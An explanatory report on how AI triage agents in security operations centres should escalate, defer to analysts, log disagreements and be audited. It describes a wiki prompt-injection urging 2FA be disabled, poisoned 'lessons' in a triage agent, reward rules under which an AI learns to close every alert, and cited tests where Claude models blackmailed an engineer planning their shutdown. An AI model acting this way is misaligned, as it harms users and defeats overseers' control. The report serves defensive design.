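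If an analyst's account looks suspicious, the AI should hold a closure until another person confirms it. For example, the account might be closing an alert about itself, working from a device the SOC has never seen, or closing dozens of alerts in a minute. The AI should contact the other person through a channel the account doesn't control, such as a phone number from the staff directory, because confirmation from the suspect account would be useless.

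OpenAI gave a related example in the 2025 version. A user asks the model to follow security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has edited the page to say that two-factor authentication should be turned off. The right response is to ask the user before doing anything. Asking works because the attacker controls the wiki and not the user's account. If the attacker controls the account, the AI needs to check with a second person.

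Anthropic tells its models to be less wary of an unverified message if it asks for more caution, so the AI can follow an instruction to keep an alert open without much checking. An instruction to lock an account also sounds cautious, but the AI should verify it because an attacker could use it to shut out the person investigating them.

The biggest risk in this rule is that the AI could treat any disagreement as a sign of compromise, which would let it ignore any analyst it disagreed with. The SOC should therefore list the signs in advance and base them on how the account behaves, never on the verdicts it gives. Even when the signs are present, the AI should only hold the closure and make the phone call, and leave it to a person to lock the analyst out. If the analyst just has a new laptop, one phone call will clear up the mistake.

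### An account takeover, step by step

Suppose someone signs in at 2:10 a.m. to the account of an employee who pays suppliers. The password is correct, and someone approves the login on the employee's phone. The login comes from a foreign country and a device the company hasn't registered. Four minutes later, the person creates a mail rule that hides any message containing the word "invoice". The AI checks the complete mail log and finds that the account hasn't sent anything yet. It judges the alert malicious.

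At 2:15, the AI ends the account's sessions, an action the SOC has approved in advance. If the employee is really working, they lose a minute or two, while a fraudulent payment could cost many thousands of dollars. The AI also messages the on-call analyst, then phones them at 2:20. At 2:24, the person signs in again with the same password. Since nobody has answered, the AI blocks further sign-ins. If nobody has answered by 2:30, it calls the manager.

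If the analyst had answered the first message, the next steps would have depended on the reply:

- **The analyst closes the alert because the employee is traveling.** The AI replies once that travel doesn't explain the mail rule. Because the account can pay suppliers, a second analyst gets the evidence and phones the employee. If the employee made the rule, the alert closes and the AI drops the matter. It reopens the alert only if something new turns up, such as an email from the account asking a supplier to change its bank details.
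- **The analyst agrees that it's an attack but refuses to block the account, because the employee has to run payroll at 6 a.m.** The AI doesn't block it or reset the password instead. It sends the incident lead the evidence and the analyst's reason, and the lead might ask a colleague to run payroll.
- **The reply closes the alert, but it comes from an analyst's account that signed in that night from the same foreign address.** The AI keeps the alert open and phones a second analyst.

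If the device had instead been on the register and the employee's calendar had shown a trip, the AI might have judged the login benign, while an analyst who noticed the mail rule suspected an attack. The AI would then send the analyst the device record and the calendar entry, admit that neither explains the rule, and leave the alert open until the analyst had spoken to the employee.

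## What to record when the AI and the analyst disagree

After an analyst overrules an AI, the ticket may show only the final verdict, with no sign that the AI disagreed or was unsure.

Banstola and colleagues could reconstruct the disagreements at the university SOC because the Companion logged the prompts, its responses, its tool activity and evidence, the version of its instructions and the time of each step. But nothing recorded what the analysts thought before they read the AI's draft, or whether an alert later turned out to be an attack. Without those two facts, nobody can tell which side was right. A SOC can collect both if it plans to from the start.

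### The fields

| Field | What the SOC stores | What it can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The full alert, its time and the rule's version | Run the same case again |
| Evidence | Copies of the records that each side opened | Tell whether the two sides had the same facts |
| Searches | Each query, its source and period, and whether it found something, found nothing or failed | Tell "nothing happened" from "nobody could look" |
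| AI version | The model and its instructions | Trace a mistake to the setup that caused it |
| Verdicts | Every verdict, with its time and confidence | See who changed their mind, or check whether confidence means anything |
| Order | Whether the analyst judged before seeing the AI's verdict | Separate independent agreement from automation bias |
| Reason | The fact behind an override and where to check it | Correct the AI, or notice that the reason was false |
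| Decision-maker | Who made the final decision, and under which rule | Ask that person about it, or fix the rule |
| Action | What anyone did or refused to do, and when | Measure the cost of delays and needless disruption |
| Outcome | What the activity turned out to be, and how the SOC knows | Work out which side was right |

Software can fill in most of the record, so the analyst only has to type a verdict and a reason. In the earlier queue of 10,000 alerts, analysts would dismiss about 47 of the AI's malicious verdicts. At 30 seconds each, writing the reasons would take about 24 minutes.

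The analyst's reason is the hardest field to get right. A menu of standard reasons isn't enough, because an analyst could choose Microsoft Sentinel's "benign positive" either after checking that a scan was scheduled or on a hunch. But if the form requires a detailed reason, some analysts will invent one. Analysts are often right without being able to explain why, so the form should let them write "looks normal, can't say why". The SOC will then at least know that the verdict rests on experience and not on a record.

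The evidence field is also incomplete, because software can log which pages an analyst opened but not which ones they read or what they already knew about the machine.

The outcome should start as "unknown" and stay that way until someone learns more. If the form fills in "harmless" whenever nobody complains, every verdict that missed an attack will count as correct until someone notices the attack.

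The SOC should keep the automatic fields for every alert, including those where the AI and the analyst agreed, because a file of only disagreements would leave out every attack that both missed.

### A completed record

Suppose an alert fires because the file-encoding program certutil ran on the laptop of an employee who pays suppliers. The SOC has picked this alert for a check in which the analyst judges it before seeing the AI's verdict.

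| Time | Written by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 3, 14:06 | Detection tool | Rule 112, version 7: certutil encoded a file on laptop FIN-22. Full alert attached. |
| 14:07 | Search program | Laptop's process log, 13:00–14:07: found 2 records. The employee's account ran the command on "prices.xlsx". |
| 14:07 | Search program | Office network log, 14:00–14:07: found nothing. The laptop was on a home network, which this log doesn't cover. |
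| 14:08 | Search program | Laptop's connection log: failed, no reply. |
| 14:08 | AI (model and instructions: version 12) | Malicious, confidence 0.80, citing the process log. Unresolved: whether the file left the laptop. Recommends isolating the laptop. |
| 14:15 | Ticket system | Analyst A opened the alert and the change calendar. AI's verdict hidden. |
| 14:19 | Analyst A | Benign, fairly sure. Reason: certificate renewal this afternoon, change 4471. |
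| 14:20 | Ticket system | Showed analyst A the AI's verdict and evidence. |
| 14:21 | Analyst A | Still benign, same reason. Closes the alert and refuses isolation. |
| 14:21 | AI | Objects once: change 4471 covers a web server, not this laptop, and the file is a spreadsheet. |
| 14:22 | Ticket system | Keeps the alert open under the rule for staff who pay suppliers. Sends analyst B the evidence without either verdict. |
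| 14:40 | Analyst B | Benign, sure. Phoned the employee, who encoded a price list to paste into a supplier's text-only form. Closes the alert. No containment. |
| Nov 4, 09:10 | Search program | Laptop's connection log, second attempt: found 1 upload, to the supplier's website. |
| Nov 4, 09:30 | Analyst B | Outcome: harmless. The upload matches the employee's account. |

Analyst A reached the correct conclusion through faulty reasoning, and the AI had a fairly good reason for its mistake. A ticket that recorded only "false positive, certificate renewal" would omit both facts. An AI trained on that ticket could learn to ignore certutil whenever someone is renewing a certificate, which an attacker could exploit.

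The record also shows an easy improvement. If the first query to the laptop's connection log had succeeded, the AI could have seen the upload at 14:08 and asked about the supplier's website instead of recommending isolation.

### Why nobody should overwrite an entry

If the successful search on November 4 had replaced the failed one, it would look as if the AI had seen the upload and called it malicious anyway. To judge a decision fairly, a reviewer needs to know what information was available at the time. Corrections should therefore be new entries that point to the old ones.

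Neither the AI nor the analyst should be able to edit the record of their own decision. An analyst who missed an attack may be tempted to rewrite their stated reason to make it look better, and an intruder using that analyst's account would want to erase much more of the record. An AI could damage the record without intending to hide anything, for example by deleting its failed searches when asked to tidy up a ticket.

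The AI and the analyst can each add their own verdict and reasons, but a separate program should record the searches, as in the ledger that Tsegai and colleagues built for AIDA. Someone outside the SOC should control the storage. A small company without such a person could pay an outside provider for storage that blocks changes for a fixed period.

The SOC can also make tampering visible with hashes. A hash is a short code that software computes from data, and even a small change to the data gives a different code. Each entry's code covers the entry itself and the code before it:

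code of entry *n* = hash(entry *n*, code of entry *n* − 1)

If someone changes the AI's 14:08 verdict, the code for that entry no longer matches, and neither do the codes after it. A person who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the SOC should regularly copy the latest code to a system that its own staff can't alter. This method can't reveal that an entry was false from the start or that nobody wrote one.

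### Why searches are better evidence than explanations

An AI's explanation is more text from the same model that reached the verdict. For example, the Companion invented a tunnel address that appeared in none of its lookups. If the AI in the certutil example had written "no outgoing transfer found", that would have been true but misleading. The search entries show that one search failed and the other covered the wrong network.

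The UK AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. This is another reason not to depend on a model's account of its reasoning.

The SOC should store the results of each search along with the query, because the same query may return different results later. An outside address with a clean reputation on Tuesday may be on a list of known threats by Friday, and many logs expire within weeks. Copies take up space and can contain passwords or private messages, so the SOC should keep only the records that the AI or analyst retrieved and limit who can open them.

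The AI's explanation is still worth keeping because it may offer a clue to why the AI gave one record more weight than another, which its searches don't show. But reviewers should treat the explanation as a claim to check.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules on logging and human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require suppliers and users to keep the logs they control, normally for at least six months. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system and reverse its output, and that its design helps them stay aware of automation bias.

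None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) left the four articles unchanged but postponed their start to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I. Systems in use before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, though suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

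Most SOC tools probably won't be high-risk even then. The closest category in Annex III covers safety components of critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* (ai-act-law.eu), part of the Act's explanatory text, excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes".

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of what falls inside and outside the high-risk category for critical infrastructure. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the category excludes an AI that monitors the cybersecurity of an energy grid's networks but includes one that looks for anomalies in the grid's operating data to monitor functions such as load distribution or shutdown.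 The category also covers only operators that a government has designated as critical.

The word "solely" could matter a lot for an AI that handles both cybersecurity and physical safety. If a power company lets its triage agent shut down equipment to prevent physical damage, it will be hard to argue that the agent is only a cybersecurity tool.

The exclusion doesn't cover the whole Act either. Under the draft guidelines, cybersecurity AI may be high-risk when it is part of a regulated product (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2026). That might affect an AI built into a medical device to protect it, but is unlikely to affect an ordinary SOC tool.

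Article 4 of the AI Act, as the European Union amended it in July 2026, already requires organizations to take measures to support their staff's understanding of the AI they use, whether or not it is high-risk. Organizations don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires organizations to document every breach of personal data. They must also notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If an AI flagged an alert as malicious on Monday, an analyst closed it, and the security team discovered the breach on Friday, the regulator might ask why the 72 hours didn't start on Monday. A record of the evidence and the analyst's reason for closing the alert would help the organization answer.

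NIST's guidance is voluntary for most US companies. Its 2012 incident guide recommended a timestamp for every step and the incident handler's signature. The 2025 replacement recommends recording the actions taken in an investigation and preserving the records' integrity and provenance (where they came from and who has handled them). An append-only record that names the author of each entry fits both versions.

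### The privacy of the analysts

The same record shows how quickly each analyst works, how often they overrule the AI and how often they turn out to be wrong, so a manager could easily use it to rank them. Analysts who expect this can protect themselves by agreeing with the AI, since a mistake is easier to defend when the AI made it too. If they do, the SOC will lose the independent judgment it set up the record to capture.

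The GDPR covers these records because they are about identifiable people. An employer needs a legal basis for keeping them, has to tell analysts what it collects and why, and shouldn't collect more or keep it longer than that purpose requires. For their voluntary study, Banstola and colleagues asked every employee of the SOC for consent, but an employer usually can't rely on consent because staff may not feel free to refuse. Some countries add their own rules. In Germany, for example, a works council, which represents employees, has a say over technology that can monitor their behavior or performance.

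A second AI that scores analysts from these logs could fall under stricter rules than the triage AI. Annex III includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that the draft guidelines interpret the employment category broadly, and that an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes automated processing that evaluates someone's performance at work. From December 2027, an employer would also have to inform workers and their representatives before using such a system.

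A SOC can reduce the risk by replacing names with codes and storing the list that matches codes to names separately. Managers would see totals, and only someone investigating a specific alert could look up the name. The SOC can also delete a name from the list without changing the log or its hashes, so the deletion doesn't break the rule against overwriting. It might delete names after six months and keep the log for longer, since some breaches take many months to surface.

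Using codes instead of names does little to conceal analysts' identities in a small team. At the university SOC, three analysts handled nearly all the tickets in the study, and anyone with the shift schedule could probably work out who was who. A written promise about how managers will use the records matters more in a team that small. It could rule out discipline for honest mistakes but allow an investigation if someone appears from the records to have closed alerts without opening them.

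## How the AI can be trained to escalate and defer

A SOC can use one correction from an analyst to change how the AI handles all similar alerts from then on. Analysts then don't have to fix the same mistake again, but if the correction was wrong, the AI will keep repeating the error.

### How analysts teach Microsoft's triage agent

Microsoft's alert triage agent keeps correcting a verdict separate from teaching a rule:

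1. The analyst changes the agent's classification of an alert and gives a reason. The system stores the reason for auditing, and the agent doesn't learn from it.
2. If the analyst chooses to teach the agent, the agent turns the reason into a general rule, called a lesson, and shows the analyst a preview.
3. The software checks that the lesson is relevant to the email and doesn't conflict with earlier feedback.
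4. The analyst saves the lesson. The agent then uses it as supporting evidence when it judges similar alerts, unless an administrator rejects it.

The separation makes sense because an analyst who knows that one email was harmless may not know a rule that covers the next one. Microsoft's examples show how much the wording matters. A good lesson is that any email claiming to be from a benefits provider must come from one named domain, while a bad one is that an email is legitimate if its subject line has a positive tone.

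Analysts can teach the agent only about email and collaboration alerts, although it also triages some cloud and identity alerts. They can give feedback once per alert, and that feedback can only steer the agent toward a verdict of "phishing" or "not malicious". They can't use feedback to teach the agent to ask for help when it is unsure.

Suppose an analyst correctly clears a supplier's invoice and teaches the agent that invoices from that supplier are legitimate. A month later, an attacker takes over the supplier's mailbox and sends an invoice with new bank details. The earlier lesson makes the agent more likely to judge the email legitimate, so it may close the alert, and then an analyst probably won't see it.

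The conflict check wouldn't catch this, because it compares a lesson with earlier feedback and doesn't test whether the lesson is correct. It could even make the bad lesson harder to correct. If another analyst later tries to teach the opposite, the software reports a conflict, and the analyst has to reword the new lesson or get the old one rejected. An analyst with the same permissions as the agent can add a lesson alone, but only a security administrator can reject one.

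Lessons that make the agent more suspicious are less dangerous, because analysts will see the false alarms they cause. A SOC should therefore ask a second person to approve any lesson that lets the agent close more alerts, and set an expiry date for it.

Microsoft has tested another safeguard in the system that ranks incidents for its customers. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) describes a score that adds up many features of an incident, such as the attack technique and the importance of the machine. Each analyst vote to show a feature more often raises its weight by about 12%, up to a maximum of double after six votes in a row. Votes in the other direction can at most halve the weight, so even a long run of bad feedback can't remove a feature from the score. Microsoft hasn't switched this option on for customers, and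 a limit like this is harder to apply to lessons written as sentences.

### Learning to defer

Microsoft's lessons change how the agent classifies emails, but not when it hands one to a person. Research on when a model should hand over a case is called "learning to defer". The name is a little misleading in a SOC, because the model learns to escalate an alert before anyone has disagreed with it, not to accept an analyst's decision after a disagreement.

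Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard method, which trains the AI's verdicts and its handover rule together. For each alert in the training data:

loss = (1 − *r*) × *A* + *r* × *H*

Here *r* is 1 if the model hands the alert to the analyst and 0 if it doesn't. *A* is 1 if the AI's verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right, and *H* is the same for the analyst's verdict. Training adjusts the AI's verdicts and its handoff decisions together to minimize the average loss, so the AI can improve on the alerts it keeps instead of those that analysts already judge well.

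The best rule under this loss is to hand over an alert when the analyst is more likely than the AI to be right. Suppose the model has estimated these chances from past alerts:

| Alert | Chance the AI is right | Chance the analyst is right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled security scan | 98% | 90% | AI |
| Tunnel on a student's laptop | 60% | 92% | Analyst |
| Unfamiliar encrypted traffic | 60% | 55% | AI |

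On these three alerts, the AI alone would make 0.82 mistakes on average, the analyst alone would make 0.63, and dividing the work this way would result in 0.50. The AI is just as unsure about the encrypted traffic as about the tunnel, but the analyst would do even worse than the AI on the traffic. A rule that hands over every alert the AI is unsure about would still send the traffic to the analyst.

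Counting all mistakes equally doesn't work well when attacks are rare. Few analysts could beat the accuracy of an AI that calls every alert benign, so the model would learn to hand almost no alerts to them.

The model needs to compare costs instead. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) describes a rule that hands over a case only when the AI's expected loss exceeds the person's by more than a set amount. In a SOC, that amount could be the cost of a review. If false alarms cost nothing, the threshold is the same as in the earlier rule for closing alerts. At the costs assumed for that rule, and with an analyst who catches 83% of attacks, the AI should hand over any alert with more than about a 0.25% chance of being an attack.

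A SOC can also add this rule to a trained model that it buys from a vendor.

### When analysts are busy or tired

Analysts can handle only so many alerts, and each one tires them. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) trained a model with upper and lower limits on how many cases it hands over. During training, the penalty for handing over a case increases when the model exceeds the upper limit, and the penalty for keeping a case increases when it falls below the lower limit.

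The researchers also simulated people whose accuracy changes with their workload. One simulated person starts at 80% accuracy, improves to 95% after warming up, then declines toward 50%. The model learns that a handover now makes the person less reliable later, which gives it an incentive to reserve handovers for the cases where the person helps most.

Mou and colleagues instead let the model estimate a person's current reliability from their recent answers. They cite a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared about 83% of normal mammograms in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. In their own test, the model sorted images with help from a simulated person based on a real worker whose accuracy fell sharply partway through. Adjusting for the decline raised combined accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%. The gain was similar when they replayed the worker's actual answers.

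Neither team tested SOC analysts, and copying their approach too closely could be dangerous. As the person tires, the model makes more of the decisions itself. That is reasonable when someone has to label an image immediately, but a SOC can often leave an alert open for the next shift or send it to another analyst. A model that can't choose either option would close more alerts itself when the analyst is tired.

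### A test on security alerts

In *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to security alerts. Four ordinary machine learning models together rate each alert as critical, high, medium, low or normal. Another model then accepts the rating or hands the alert to an analyst, and learns from whether the analyst changes the rating.

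The simulation covered 12 weeks of work with about 400 alerts an hour, drawn from two public datasets of network traffic. The simulated analyst had 48 minutes an hour for reviews, and each review took from 1 minute for a normal alert to 4.5 minutes for a critical one.

On the first dataset, UNSW-NB15, the number of critical alerts with the wrong rating fell from 1,344 to 197. But the original models had rated nearly all of those 1,344 alerts "high", and most SOCs would investigate them anyway. The number of critical alerts rated medium or low fell from 10 to 2.

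The gain mattered more on the other dataset, CICIDS2017, where the original models rated 3,007 threats as normal. A simpler rule, which handed over an alert when fewer than three of the four models agreed, reduced that number to 2,816, and the new system reduced it to 3. However, these counts seem to leave out most of the queue, because the analyst ran out of time and 90% of the alerts never reached the handover step. The system also checked alerts in order of their original rating, so threats that the models mistook for normal traffic were among the last to be checked.

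Jalalvand and colleagues also report that on UNSW-NB15, the new system handed over 37% fewer alerts in its last 500 hours (10 an hour) than in its first 500 (16 an hour). The simpler rule handed over very few alerts on that dataset. On CICIDS2017, the new system's rate stayed at 13 an hour.

The largest problem is that the simulated analyst was never wrong, because the researchers used the datasets' correct answers as its feedback. Real analysts got about one alert in six wrong in the tests described earlier. The system also stores each analyst's rating and applies it automatically when the same alert comes back, with no way to revise it, so a real analyst's mistake could spread much like a bad lesson in Microsoft's agent. Ndichu and colleagues put the study in their lowest tier of evidence and criticize its simulated feedback and unusual measure of accuracy.

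### Learning from analysts' past closures

A SOC that has triaged alerts for years already has many examples to train on. In *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) used such a history from Sophos, which monitors other organizations' systems. Their data covered 1.2 million alerts over six months, and analysts had placed 13% of them in an investigation.

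The system learns to score alerts by how likely an analyst would be to investigate them. It bases the score on how analysts recently handled alerts of the same type or alerts involving the same account or machine, and on longer-term trends. If analysts have just confirmed that someone broke into an account, the next alert about that account gets a higher score. The system closes alerts whose scores are low enough.

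During six months of live use, the system processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a reported false negative rate of 1.36%. If analysts would have investigated 13% of all 3.1 million, the system closed more than 5,000 alerts that they would have wanted to see. The harm may be smaller, because an investigation contained about five alerts on average, and if the system closed one, the others could still reveal the attack.

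This is better evidence than a simulation, since the system worked on a real queue. But Sophos labels any alert that analysts don't investigate as benign. If an analyst closes an alert about a real attack, the system will therefore learn that closing it was correct. A low error rate against those labels would show that the system agrees with analysts, including when they miss an attack.

A SOC that copies this method should also keep the AI's own closures out of the history it learns from. Otherwise, each alert the AI closes would make it more likely to close similar ones later, even if no analyst had reviewed any of them.

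### Why overrides are unreliable labels

An override records an analyst's decision, which may be wrong. At the error rates in Microsoft's phishing trial, an AI that treated analysts' dismissals of its warnings as correct would learn the wrong answer about half the time.

When attacks are rarer, most dismissals are right, but the wrong ones do more harm to the AI's training. In the earlier queue of 10,000 alerts, analysts would dismiss about one of the nine attacks that the AI flags, which is a large loss when it has so few attacks to learn from.

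Other overrides have no clear right answer, as with most of the seven verdict conflicts at the university SOC. A label that was correct when an analyst wrote it can also be wrong a year later, for example if the organization no longer tolerates the old software that set off the alert.

Jalalvand and colleagues suggest having several analysts review a label before the system stores it, or having experts regularly remove bad labels. A SOC can also train on confirmed outcomes where it has them, and exclude overrides whose reasons nobody can check. Both approaches leave fewer training examples. The university SOC had only 33 overrides toward a benign verdict, so removing the doubtful ones would leave very little to train on.

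### Alerts that never get a label

When the AI closes alerts automatically, its verdicts determine which alerts it can learn from. In the 10,000-alert queue, analysts would see the AI's false alarms but not the attack it missed. Their feedback can therefore correct the AI for being too suspicious, but almost never for not being suspicious enough. After several rounds of training on this feedback, the AI could raise far fewer false alarms but miss more attacks, while every measure based on the feedback improved.

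Labeling closed alerts as benign by default would make the AI more confident about closing attacks like the ones it missed.

Mou and colleagues describe a similar problem with judging people. Their model gets feedback on a person's accuracy only from the cases it hands over, so if it stops handing cases to someone who is tired, it can't detect when they have recovered. They suggest occasionally handing over a case to get feedback. Randomly re-reviewing closed alerts provides the same kind of feedback. If analysts review one closed alert in 100, each resulting label should count 100 times in training, because it also represents 99 alerts that nobody checked. This corrects the bias on average, but a single mistaken label also counts 100 times.

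### Rewards that teach the wrong habit

Developers can also train an AI by giving it points for good decisions and taking points away for bad ones. The AI learns whatever behavior earns the most points, which may not be what the SOC wanted.

Suppose the AI can close all 10,000 alerts, escalate the 109 that look malicious, or escalate everything. Assume that a review always catches the attack. These are the total points under three reward rules:

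| Reward rule | Close everything | Escalate the 109 | Escalate everything | What the AI learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for closing a harmless alert or escalating an attack | 9,990 | 9,899 | 10 | Close everything |
| −100 for each missed attack | −1,000 | −100 | 0 | Escalate everything |
| −1 for each review, −488 for each missed attack | −4,880 | −597 | −10,000 | Escalate the 109 |

Under the rule that rewards correct decisions, the AI scores highest by missing all ten attacks, because escalating the 109 alerts would lose it about 100 points for false alarms and gain it only 9 for catching attacks. The rule that penalizes only missed attacks doesn't count analysts' time, so the AI loses nothing by escalating every alert. The last rule uses the earlier cost estimates of $100 for a review and $48,800 for a missed attack.

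The weights don't have to be very exact. The AI will learn to escalate the 109 alerts as long as the penalty for a missed attack is between about 12 and 9,900 times the penalty for a review. A ratio of ten, which may sound cautious, is too low, because the AI then gets the most reward by closing every alert. The range depends on the base rate of attacks, so a SOC can't safely reuse weights that worked on a test set full of attacks.

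Jalalvand and colleagues' model earns 9 points for handing over an alert that the analyst changes to critical and 1 point if the analyst changes it to normal. It loses 5 points if the analyst agrees with the original rating. It gets 0 points for keeping an alert, even a critical one with the wrong rating. It's hard to see from these numbers alone, but looking at one alert at a time, the model gains from handing over a critical alert only if the original rating has at least a 36% chance of being wrong. That threshold might suit a simulation with very little analyst time, but many SOCs would want a person to look much sooner.

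Using real analysts creates another problem, because this reward depends on whether they disagree with the AI. In Microsoft's trial, analysts who saw the AI's false "benign" verdicts corrected only 54% of them. If analysts corrected wrong ratings at the same rate here, the 36% would rise to 66%. The model would learn to stop escalating because analysts were accepting its mistakes. A SOC could avoid some of this by hiding the AI's rating during reviews used for training.

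### Training on reasons

A SOC also needs an AI that will object to an analyst's decision once, accept the answer, and not look for a way around a refusal. Model developers mostly train this behavior before a SOC buys the model, and they can't train it on every situation that might arise there. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of training carry over to new situations in *Teaching Claude Why*.

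They used fictional tests that put Anthropic's Claude models in a dilemma. In one, an AI agent learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and it has information that it could use for blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average across three such tests. The researchers then trained it on different sets of examples, measured here in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

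| Training examples | Size | Misbehavior afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An AI behaves well in dilemmas like those in the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more reasoning about the AI's values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training the model on thousands of good decisions helped only a little. Examples that also explained the decision worked much better. The advice examples worked as well as a set 28 times larger that resembled the test, and the model trained on them also did best on a broader set of automated checks. Training on dilemmas that resemble the test can fix the test result without fixing the model's behavior elsewhere.

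Kutasov and colleagues say, roughly, that reasons matter more than actions, but their training sets also differed in quality. To make the advice examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution better, and without that step, misbehavior was 19%. The rewriting may have added better reasons or just produced better answers. The researchers say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

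The findings suggest a simple experiment on deference rules. A developer could train separate models on two sets of examples in which an AI accepts an analyst's refusal to isolate a machine. In one set, the AI would simply comply, and in the other it would explain that the analyst may know what the machine does, that the AI can't check this itself, and that the incident lead can still overturn the refusal. In a third set, the AI could advise a junior analyst who thinks a senior colleague wrongly closed an alert. The developer should then test all the models on disagreements that look nothing like the training examples.

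Kutasov and colleagues used a similar rule. To generate their most effective test-like examples, they told the model to be honest, to argue openly against rules it found unjust, and to leave the final decision to humans. They measured whether the model blackmailed or sabotaged anyone, but not whether it accepted an analyst's verdict on an alert. They also ran most of the experiments on two smaller types of Claude model, so other models may respond differently.

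Training an AI to defer could also go too far. It might drop a correct objection as soon as an analyst sounds confident, or obey an attacker using an analyst's account. The training examples should therefore include cases where the AI ought to hold an alert open and phone a second person. They should also give the AI tools to use. Anthropic had trained its Claude 4 models for safety mostly on ordinary conversations, and Kutasov and colleagues think this left a gap when the models worked as agents. Adding tool descriptions to the training conversations improved behavior on the tests, even though the model never needed the tools.

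An AI can't infer from good reasons for escalating how likely an alert is to be an attack, or what an hour of an analyst's time costs this month. A SOC should keep its escalation threshold in a setting outside the model, so that it can change the threshold without retraining.

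## How to audit the AI, the analysts and the rules

Two teams can overrule an AI equally often and get very different results. Suppose each team triages 1,000 alerts with the same AI, which is wrong about 100 of them, and each team overrides 60 of its verdicts:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, analyst accepts | 890 | 846 |
| AI right, analyst overrides | 10 | 54 |
| AI wrong, analyst accepts | 50 | 94 |
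| AI wrong, analyst overrides | 50 | 6 |
| Wrong final verdicts | 60 | 148 |

Both teams have an override rate of 6% and an agreement rate of 94%. But team A cut the number of wrong verdicts from 100 to 60, while team B raised it to 148.

### Measures built on the four outcomes

The first four rows are the possible outcomes when an analyst accepts or overrides an AI verdict. They give a SOC three more useful measures:

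- **Overrides that were right:** 83% for team A and 10% for team B.
- **AI mistakes that analysts corrected:** 50% and 6%.
- **Right verdicts that analysts spoiled:** 1% and 6%.

Team B overrode 6% of the AI's right verdicts and 6% of its wrong ones, which is no better than choosing alerts to override at random. A SOC should calculate these measures separately for benign and malicious verdicts, because correcting a false "benign" can stop an attack, while correcting a false "malicious" mostly saves time.

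Overrides can easily do more harm than good. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. People overrode about 39% of its wrong verdicts and 28% of its right ones, so they had some ability to spot mistakes. But right verdicts were three times as common as wrong ones, so about two thirds of the overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Participants were right 64% of the time, compared with 75% if they had accepted every verdict.

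Accuracy can also rise without anyone getting better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When Mishra and colleagues showed people more of the AI's reasoning, accuracy rose from 62% with the simplest display to 67% with the most detailed. People accepted more of the AI's correct verdicts (77% instead of 68%) but overrode fewer of the wrong ones (35% instead of 44%, a drop that could be chance). A SOC that redesigns its AI's reports could therefore mistake analysts agreeing with the AI more often for an improvement in their judgment.

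Even the four outcomes don't show how much the AI influenced anyone, because an analyst who accepts a benign verdict might have called the alert benign anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and describes two measures based on the verdict each person gave before seeing the AI's. The first is how often people who were initially wrong switch to the AI's right answer, and the second is how often people who were initially right keep their answer when the AI is wrong. Twenty of the experiments used novices, so researchers have hardly tried these measures on professionals.

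A SOC that can't collect first verdicts can hide the AI's verdict on some randomly chosen alerts. Berger and colleagues used a comparison of this kind to estimate how often people accept advice they would otherwise have disagreed with:

acceptance = (agreement when people see the verdict − agreement when they don't) / (disagreement when they don't)

Applied to the averages from Microsoft's trial, this gives about 60% for correct benign verdicts and 35% for the planted false ones.

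### What vendors' agreement rates leave out

In February 2025, the security company CrowdStrike announced an AI triage tool that had a "more than 98% agreement rate" with the company's own analysts (CrowdStrike, 2025). In a December post, the company called this figure "decision accuracy", although according to a footnote it still measured how often the AI matched those analysts (CrowdStrike, 2025).

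Neither post gives the number of alerts, the share that were attacks, or how many attacks the AI missed. In the earlier queue of 10,000 alerts, 98% agreement would leave 200 disagreements, which could include all ten attacks. The 98% rate would be more impressive if attacks were common among the alerts CrowdStrike used.

The analysts' verdicts aren't an independent check on the AI either. CrowdStrike says in another post that the analysts' decisions train the AI and that they use the company's agents extensively in their investigations. If they saw the AI's verdicts before giving their own, some of the agreement could be automation bias. CrowdStrike also cites a perfect detection score in a 2025 evaluation by MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. That score measures attack detection, not how often the triage agent would dismiss the resulting alerts.

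The other evidence on commercial tools is limited too. Bono works for the agent's vendor, Sophos used its own analysts' decisions as the correct answers, and the Cloud Security Alliance used simulated scenarios. There doesn't seem to be a published, independent audit of a deployed triage AI that reports how many attacks it wrongly closed. Until one exists, a buyer should ask the vendor how many attacks were in its test, how many the AI missed, and whether the people who decided the correct answers had seen the AI's verdict.

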